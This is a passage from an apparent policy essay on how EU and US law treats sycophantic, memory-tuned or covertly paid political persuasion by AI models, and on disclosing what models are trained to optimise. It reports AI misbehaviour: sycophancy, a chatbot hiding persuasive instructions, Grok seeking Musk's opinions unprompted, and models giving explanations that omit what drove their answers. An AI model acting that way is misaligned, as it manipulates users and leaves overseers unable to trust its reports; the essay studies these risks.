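Consumer groups broadly support the package, and BEUC expects clearer safeguards from it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Others think it leaves the business model alone. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, criticises the Commission for failing to protect people from online tracking and data trading. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal has the same fear about the off switch. Dachwitz's criticism is more serious for user-tuned systems, because the company may still build a profile of the user even if the switch is improved.

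### Paid influence over a vote

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, fits variant B much better than consumer law does. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages in any form that are published by or for a political actor, or that are "liable and designed" to influence a referendum, an election or a law. The messages are normally paid for, but a campaign's in-house work also counts.

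The regulation does not cover private opinions. It also does not cover political content for which a publisher has editorial responsibility, unless someone else pays for it. The definition does not mention conversations with a chatbot, but "by any means" is wide enough to include them. In variant B, a client pays the operator to produce arguments meant to change votes, so the paragraph Anna reads should count as a political advertisement even without proof that it changed her mind.

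The operator would have to label the message as political advertising, name the sponsor and identify the referendum. It would also have to provide a notice with details such as the amount paid and whether it used targeting. The sponsor has to tell the operator that the advertisement is political. In the three months before the vote, most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising.

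A label would not make variant B lawful, because the regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. The company must have collected the data from the person concerned, who must have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Anna agreed only to let her assistant remember political topics. Even explicit consent would not be enough, because the regulation prohibits profiling based on political opinions. The operator could lawfully show every user the same labelled case against the cap, but could not use Anna's recorded views to write a version for her.

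Enforcement is likely to be the weak point. National authorities can impose fines of up to 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover, but they first have to discover the payment. Researchers can photograph a poster or collect advertisements from a social network, but the operator's message appears only in private conversations and is worded slightly differently each time. The best evidence would therefore be the contract with the client or the system prompt.

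Variants A and C normally fall outside these rules. In variant A, nobody paid for the message or designed it to influence the vote, and in variant C, Anna asked for it. The case is harder if the assistant's owner dislikes rent caps and has it argue against them without an outside client, since this could count as an in-house campaign. The owner might call it editorial opinion, but a company that presents its assistant as a neutral tool would struggle to claim a newspaper's editorial responsibility.

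OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and has since brought them to Europe. At the outset, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also ruled out advertisements next to conversations about politics. Users can easily recognise a labelled box below an answer. If a company paid for the content of the answer itself, that would be the commercial equivalent of variant B. If the paid content promoted a product, the directive's existing blacklist could apply, because it prohibits undisclosed paid advertisements in search results.

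### Rules for companion chatbots

Other laws regulate the relationship between a chatbot and its user. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 is the separate child safety proposal that mentions addictive design. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that providers of AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general conversational chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Slow changes in political opinion are hard to measure for the same reason. The proposal aims to protect minors and would do little for an adult like Anna.

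California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. A general assistant with memory may meet this definition even if its developer sells it as a work tool. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

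Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish details of it. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, stresses that people can therefore sue without waiting for a regulator, and lists other companion-chatbot laws in New York and Connecticut.

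None of these Californian duties concerns what the system optimises for. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. The enacted law would require a notice telling Anna that her assistant is an AI, which she already knows, and would not affect variants A and B.

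China's rules go further in regulating design. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025 and issued the final interim measures with four other government bodies in April 2026. The final measures took effect on 15 July. The draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

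The phrase "unreasonable decisions" is not limited to purchases, so it could in principle cover the political influence that EU consumer law misses. But officials would judge what is reasonable. The draft combined this protection with content rules that require chatbots to uphold official values, so a Chinese provider could break the law by giving a user a balanced account of a forbidden subject.

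### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban on manipulative AI. Its main consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a general prohibition of deceptive and unfair practices in commerce.

A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or choice regarding a product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under longstanding FTC policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

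The FTC could therefore treat variant B much as an EU consumer authority would. If the operator advertised an independent assistant while secretly selling its answers, it deceived customers about the product. The FTC does not regulate the truth of political arguments. Unfairness would be harder to prove because a changed vote is not the usual kind of injury. However, Anna could hardly have avoided an influence she didn't know about.

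In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop their characters, and test for harm to children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting a particular violation. It came close to asking what the systems are tuned towards, but it focused on minors and largely left aside political influence on adults.

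Private complaints and lawsuits have also pressured companies. Mills cites a 67-page complaint to the FTC, settlements in five wrongful-death cases, and a €5 million data protection fine in Italy for the companion app Replika. The settlements give companies a financial reason to be careful, but they set no precedent about what a chatbot may say.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government regulation of speech, and companies argue that it protects what their chatbots write. One argument is that the output is the company's own expression, because people at the company chose the training data and the rules the model should follow. Another is that users have a right to receive information, whether or not the software has a right to produce it. Critics reply that no human selected the particular words, and that a chatbot that injures its user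 is a defective product.

A federal court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the question.

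The Supreme Court had addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social networks. It said that a platform engages in expression when it selects posts according to its own content standards. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and give people what they appear to want. Variant A resembles such a feed in one respect, because Anna's ratings led to the omission and nobody at the company chose it. But her assistant also follows a written model specification, so the company could reasonably claim that the answers reflect its own standards too.

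In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). The court reasoned that whether a personalised algorithm is expressive depends on the facts. Under that reasoning, a company's records of how it tuned an assistant could affect how much constitutional protection the assistant's answers receive.

Rules about political content face the greatest resistance. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it also restricted satire and other protected speech. A law that required Anna's assistant to present both sides of the rent cap debate would face a similar challenge in the United States. In variant C, the law would also override her request for an advocate.

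A rule that only required the operator in variant B to name its client would have a better chance. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld requirements for certain political advertisements to identify who was responsible for them. The operator could cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a local school tax vote. But she was expressing her own views, and her readers could see that they had been given a campaign leaflet, whereas Anna thinks she is consulting her own assistant.

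## What developers must disclose about alignment

If the operator in variant B had to name its client, Anna would learn the most important fact about her assistant. That rule would not help her in variant A, where there is no client and the slant comes from her own ratings. There, she would need to know what the company tuned the assistant towards, what data it used and how it did the tuning. Alignment disclosure means giving this kind of information to users, regulators or researchers.

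### Who could receive what

A full explanation of Anna's answer would draw on six kinds of record, which suit different readers. Anna can check her own profile better than any official, because she knows what she believes. A list of reward signals and their weights would probably mean little to her, but an engineer at the AI Office could use it to spot a risk of sycophancy. Researchers need test results in enough detail to repeat the tests.

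The table shows what EU law entitled each of them to in early December 2026. "On request" means that the AI Office has to ask.

| Information | User | Public | Regulator | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who compared the answers, and under what instructions | Same as public | A general description of the data, without the instructions | On request | Possibly, at the largest services |
| What the reward model scores | No | No | On request | Possibly, at the largest services |
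| Model specification | No | No, but some companies publish one | On request | Possibly, at the largest services |
| System prompt | No | No, but some companies publish one | In an investigation | Possibly, at the largest services |
| Profile of a user | Her own, on request | No | In an investigation | Mostly through volunteers |
| Results of sycophancy and persuasion tests | Same as public | Sometimes a summary | On request, for models with systemic risk | Possibly, at the largest services |

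Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national authority request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The company can object that sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken security, and propose an alternative. The rule will apply to ChatGPT only when ChatGPT's new duties begin, and nobody yet knows whether researchers could request the human choices used to train a reward model.

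### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must tell people that the system is artificial and not human. The provider doesn't have to add what it tuned the system towards or whether it is using a profile of the user.

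The European Commission says a company can't put the notice only in its terms and conditions, or rely on the word "assistant", which could also describe a person. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, financial advice and long conversations with people in distress, but its examples don't include political advice.

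The notice is meant to help people decide how much to trust what a system writes. It does little to help Anna decide, because she would see the same notice in all three variants.

The guidelines might go further in one passage, where the Commission writes that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose the person they are acting for. The Commission seems to have in mind an agent that contacts strangers for its owner. But in variant B, the assistant is arguably acting for the client when it argues against the rent cap, so a regulator could try to apply the passage. The operator would reply that Article 50(1) mentions only the fact of dealing with AI, and that the guidelines are not binding.

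Article 50(3) requires companies to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. The Act defines these systems by their use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company would therefore have to tell Anna if its assistant detects fear in her voice, but not if it detects fear in her typed messages.

Article 50 leaves other information duties in place, including the duty of platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. Under consumer law, traders must describe the main characteristics of a service before a customer signs up, and the Commission accepts that these may include AI functionality. A consumer authority could argue that adapting political answers to a user's ratings is also a main characteristic, at least if the company knows how strongly the adaptation affects the answers.

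### What the AI Office can ask for

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must also give it to the AI Office on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under the Act's *Annex XI*, the documentation must cover the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they look for biases in it.

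Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what each model is designed to optimise for. This comes closer to mandatory alignment disclosure than anything else in current EU law. A company might try to comply by writing that its model aims to be helpful, honest and safe, but that states an aspiration rather than the mix of reward signals that training optimises. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask for a list of the signals and their approximate weights. If Article 53 had applied when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the company would probably have had to add the new signal from user ratings to its documentation.

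Providers of models with systemic risk must provide additional documentation describing their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. Where applicable, they must also explain how the software components feed into one another. This could include the memory system, which is otherwise part of the product and not the model.

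The Annex does not mention raters' instructions, system prompts or users' profiles. Raters' instructions arguably fall under the origin and selection of data, but a company could leave them out until the AI Office asked for them. The amount of detail required also depends on the model's size and risk.

Very little of this reaches the public. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's code of practice (2025), the documentation is for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, and officials must keep it confidential. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the documentation, and its safety chapter commits them to publish a summary of their risk reports where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Signatories must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so these summaries may include some results on persuasion.

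Companies that build on a model receive a different set of facts, listed in Annex XII of the AI Act. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and the origin of its training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for. A small firm that rents a model could therefore sell a sycophantic assistant without being able to find out why it behaves that way.

Article 53 would also not apply to the operator in variant B if it rented its model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a system prompt involves no training, so the operator can insert its client's aims into the assistant without documenting them under this article.

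The European Parliament and Council left Article 53 unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under that article, providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build the model into their own systems, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Whether the public training summary covers preference data

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, with no exemption for open-source models. In principle, the summary covers preference data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that it must include data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

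The required detail depends on where the data came from. Applied to people's choices between answers, the rules work roughly as follows.

| Source of the choices | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| A public dataset | Its name, if the dataset counts as large |
| A private dataset from an outside supplier | Its name, if publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| The company's own users | Minimal information about user data |
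| Another AI model | The model's name if it is on the market, and otherwise a description of it |

A reader couldn't learn from any of these entries who the raters were or what they were asked to reward. A company could truthfully write "comparisons of answers by contractors" whether the contractors were told to favour accuracy or warmth. The European Commission also doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets about their training methods.

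A dataset's size is a poor guide to its influence here. A set of preference comparisons is tiny beside a copy of much of the web, so it may never count as large, but a slight bias in the comparisons can become a consistent tendency in the trained model. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. A novelist who wants to find out whether a company copied her books needs to know about the largest collections first.

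A company might also argue that the comparisons trained its reward model, which is separate from the assistant. This argument is weak because the Commission explicitly mentions alignment data. It fails if the company used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model.

The summary normally does not cover memory, because the Commission excludes data that a model receives while running, unless the model actively learns from it. A stored note about Anna's politics is therefore not covered. If the company used ratings to retrain the model, the summary would have to mention user data, but only in general terms.

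Even a complete list of datasets would not reveal all the bias in what a model writes. Kuenzler and Schmid distinguish data bias, which comes from skewed training data, from communication bias, which occurs when a model systematically favours some perspectives in its answers. A model could learn from balanced articles on rent caps and still give Anna only one side of the debate.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They also developed 242 measures for judging such summaries. Of these, 46 concern material scraped from websites and only 14 concern user data, which gives a rough idea of how much more information the template calls for about scraped material.

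That search took place before the AI Office could enforce the duty, so it is weak evidence of what companies do now. Since 2 August 2026, a missing or inadequate summary can lead to a fine. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began in August 2025.

### Anna's right to her own profile

Anna's strongest right is to ask the company for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), normally for free and within a month. This data includes her chats, ratings and stored memories, as well as conclusions the company has drawn about her. The volunteers in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right.

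The company must present the information in a form she can understand. If it stores her tastes as a long string of numbers, giving her a copy of them should not be enough. It must also tell her what it uses the data for. In variant B, an honest reply would have to mention political persuasion, though an operator that hides its client might not reply honestly.

A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data equal weight. The information it disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy.

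An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula, the values the firm had assigned to her and a list of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex its system is, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them.

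The judges suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This suits language models well, because the company can rerun Anna's question without her stored support for the rent cap and show her how the answer changes.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling held that an Austrian rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, was incompatible with the GDPR. An authority might, for example, let Anna learn that her ratings affect which arguments she sees while keeping the exact weights confidential.

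Her difficulty is that this right to an explanation clearly applies only to decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a phone contract can qualify, but choosing which arguments to include in a paragraph about rents probably does not. In their 2018 guidelines, EU data protection authorities similarly considered that most targeted advertising has no such effect, but that some might, for instance if it exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. Variant B is therefore more likely to qualify than variant A.

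The GDPR requires an explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves some room to extend the right to other profiling. The Court of Justice did not have to decide that question. For now, Anna can expect to get her profile but not an explanation of how it changed a particular answer. If the referendum is two weeks away, the profile may arrive after the vote.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

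The United States has no federal right of access comparable to the GDPR's, although California's privacy law lets residents request their personal information, including a business's inferences about them. The federal government has instead acted through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies must apply the order when they buy language models.

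The order's two principles require models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Variant C would pass this test, because Anna asked for an advocate. Variant B would fail, because the operator deliberately hides the slant. Variant A would probably pass, because nobody built in the slant on purpose. The exception also lets a vendor keep a political slant if it discloses the slant to users.

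Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Depending on how they plan to use a model, they can also ask for much of what an alignment disclosure would contain:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
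- the results and methods of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules

Under the last item, a company that made its assistant offer more counterarguments to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act might have to report the change to an American agency as a foreign modification.

An Office of Management and Budget memorandum tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's parameters, where practicable. It doesn't mention memory or profiles of individual users. Vendors disclose information to the agency that buys the model, so consumers may never see it. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

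Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that the policy will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has regulated developers directly since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and their assessment of those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

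The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A million slightly one-sided conversations about rents would not qualify, so a developer can comply without disclosing anything about sycophancy, user ratings or memory.

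Another Californian law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering preference data. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used for training, including fine-tuning. They must describe the types of label in any labeled dataset, and a person's choice between two answers is arguably a label. Neither this law nor the EU summary requires developers to disclose the instructions that raters received.

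American courts may limit such laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, concluding that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Developers could raise the same objection if they had to state whether an assistant is politically biased. It would be easier to defend a requirement to disclose that user ratings are one of the reward signals, because that is a fact about the product.

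The Trump administration has also opposed state disclosure laws. On 11 December 2025, the president signed an order directing officials to challenge state AI laws and identify any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. Although the order sought to limit what states could require developers to disclose on the public's behalf, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum, issued the same day, told federal agencies to demand information about the models they buy.

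### What developers publish voluntarily

Companies publish more about how they want a model to behave than about how they trained it. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It explains which instructions a model should follow when the operator and the user want different things. It also includes guidelines to avoid sycophancy and, by default, to take an objective point of view on contested subjects. Users can change this default, for example by asking for a persuasive essay.

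Outsiders can check an assistant's behaviour against a published specification. If Anna's assistant had a similar one, she could show that the company intended variant C and that variant A was a fault. Without one, the company could claim it had meant the assistant to favour her side. A specification can also be a promise to customers, so a consumer authority could treat it as misleading if the company knew its assistant regularly behaved differently. OpenAI reduces this legal risk by acknowledging that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

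Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more of the reasoning behind the rules. Claude is meant to offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, with exceptions such as an application for debating practice. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. On personalisation, Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection, but rejects flattery and encouraging use that doesn't benefit them. This standard of reflective endorsement resembles the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin recommend, but the document does not explain how Anthropic finds out what a particular user would endorse.

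Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to generate training examples and to rank possible answers, so some of the preferences in training come from a model applying written principles. Anthropic does not disclose how much these rankings count compared with human choices. Neither company's document gives the weights of the reward signals or identifies the people who compared answers.

System prompts are more specific. Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing the prompts for its assistant Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July 2025, readers could see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

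Reading a model's prompt may not be enough to predict its behavior, as another case from the same month showed. The programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and found that it searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before it answered. He found no instruction to do this in the prompt. xAI later explained that the model had apparently reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought.

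A published prompt is also a template, so it doesn't include the notes that memory adds about Anna. It normally doesn't cover other companies' products either. The operator in variant B could keep its instructions secret even if it rented a model from a developer that publishes everything about its own app.

Some developers also release test results. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that, in early measurements, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with a recent version of GPT-4o. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that gives a model paired requests from opposing sides and compares the quality of its answers. These results are useful, but they don't directly measure how a stored user profile affects a model's answers.

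Smaller developers often publish much less. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had a model card, the standard document that describes a model and its limits.

### What Anna could find out today

Suppose Anna notices that her assistant never mentions the case against the rent cap. She can open its memory page and look for notes about her politics. Because the wording of answers varies by chance, she can then ask the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off, using a new chat each time. If the missing arguments appear mostly when memory is off, her profile is probably the cause. She can't test the effect of her past ratings this way unless the company lets her exclude them.

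She could also ask the assistant why it left the arguments out, but she shouldn't rely on the reply. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models can give plausible explanations that omit what influenced their answers. In one test, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was A. The models then chose A more often and justified it without mentioning the pattern.

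In variant C, Anna would quickly find the cause, because her request for an advocate is in her settings. In variant A, she might find a note that she prefers answers without counterarguments, if the memory process wrote one and the page displays it. If the company used her ratings in a per-user reward model, she could obtain a copy of the ratings but probably not an explanation of their effect.

Variant B would be the most misleading. Anna's test would show that the profile changes the answer, and the memory page would show an accurate summary of her views, but she would not see the system prompt or the contract with the client. If the client were on her side, she would probably conclude that her assistant had simply learned to agree with her.

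## Whether disclosure would protect users, and what else could

Anna can get a copy of her profile, but she can't see how the company weighted her ratings or, in variant B, what the operator wrote in the system prompt. A law could force the company to disclose both. This would protect her only if the company can describe how it tuned the assistant, and a reader can use the description to predict what the assistant will write. Somebody must also understand the description. Then either that person must act differently because of it, or the prospect of publication must change how the company tunes its systems.

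### From a description of training to the answers

Companies can describe most of the process because they know who compared the answers, what instructions those people had and which reward signals were used. In variant B, the essential information is in a contract and a few lines of text.

Predicting behaviour from such a description is much harder. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), explains why. A recommender system usually optimises a stated measure such as viewing time, which an auditor can check. Developers train language models to be helpful, but much of their behaviour comes from human preference data, and a model can learn to confirm people's beliefs even if nobody gave it an engagement target. The company in variant A could truthfully say that it trained for helpfulness without revealing that counterarguments were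 disappearing.

Disclosing written instructions is more informative. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default behaviour of the model GPT-5.4-mini with its behaviour under three system prompts. After repeated pushback, the model finished with the right answer to 81.9% of factual questions when the prompt put accuracy before agreement, and to 8.7% when it put agreement first. Anyone who had read these two prompts could have predicted which would lead to more right answers.

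But the same reader would have learned little from the default model's prompt, which had no instruction about agreement. That model still chose the user's stated view on 71.7% of two-option questions in one test, where 50% would be neutral, and its final answer under pushback was right only 59.6% of the time. Disclosure should therefore predict behaviour best when somebody has written down an aim, as in variants B and C, and worst in variant A.

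### How well users notice for themselves

Disclosure matters less if users can already spot sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people spot it, using posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users noticed stock praise such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others ran informal tests. One startup founder proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT approved of them all. Other users reworded a question or put it to a second chatbot.

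These tests could work on Anna's assistant if she already suspected it. The study can't show how many people never become suspicious, because it drew on people who chose to discuss the problem. Exaggerated praise is also much easier to notice than a missing argument. Some users, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation, so people who notice sycophancy don't always object to it.

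Experiments suggest that people often don't see an AI's agreement with them as bias. In the written reflections that Cheng and colleagues examined, 7% of participants who had used the sycophantic AI volunteered that it was objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used the other version. This is weak evidence, because the difference could easily be chance and most participants didn't mention objectivity at all.

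In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with an AI model. They gave the default model and two openly sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. The version that put accuracy first scored lower, with an average satisfaction of 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the default. People may have disliked that this version disagreed with them or how it did so, since the prompts affected both.

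### What labels change

The simplest disclosure is to tell people that an AI wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes a message less persuasive, using 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

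The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% accepted that an AI was the author, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, and they caution that reactions to AI may have changed since 2024.

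Earlier research was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive. But people can think poorly of an argument and still change their minds, so these ratings are less informative than measured opinion change.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations shortly before the EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI took effect. They told 1,500 UK adults that a campaign promoting a policy had contacted them. A chatbot then argued for the policy. It had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The researchers varied only what participants saw around the chat.

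| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

The label added almost no information, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions roughly halved the effect. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. The remaining effect of 6.3 points does not necessarily mean that disclosure failed, because a person can know that a chatbot is an advocate and still find its facts convincing.

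This is the best evidence that disclosure could help in variant B. Anna doesn't know that any campaign is involved, so she would learn more from the disclosure than the participants did, and it might affect her more. However, the experiment covered one short conversation, and the effect could weaken as people get used to such notices. The notice revealed the position, the method and the concealment together, so the result doesn't show how much disclosing only the client's name would help.

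A warning about sycophancy seems less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another version of the banner added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

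Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither reliably made them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval for the simpler warning's effect on how sure people were that they were in the right ran from a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations to an increase of 0.03. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels could give people a false sense of protection.

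Of the many differences between the two experiments, one matters for policy: Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people what the chatbot they were using was meant to do to them, whereas the sycophancy warning described something a chatbot might do. People readily accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. For variant A, a notice that "this answer leaves out three arguments we show to users without your profile" might therefore work better than a general warning. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

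### Readers other than Anna

Supporters of disclosure can reply that regulators, researchers and journalists could read the documents on Anna's behalf. A company that expects them to do so may fix a problem before it has to disclose it.

Reports under the Digital Services Act show both the promise and the limits of this approach. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes companies' risk assessments and audits as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, therefore built a public library of the reports, with an AI assistant that searches them and returns passages with page references.

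The reports show that Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, and that its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Publication made this failure easy to find but did not end it. Companies can also disclose figures that are hard to interpret. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. An AI company could similarly report that it had corrected 2 million one-sided answers without saying how many it had missed.

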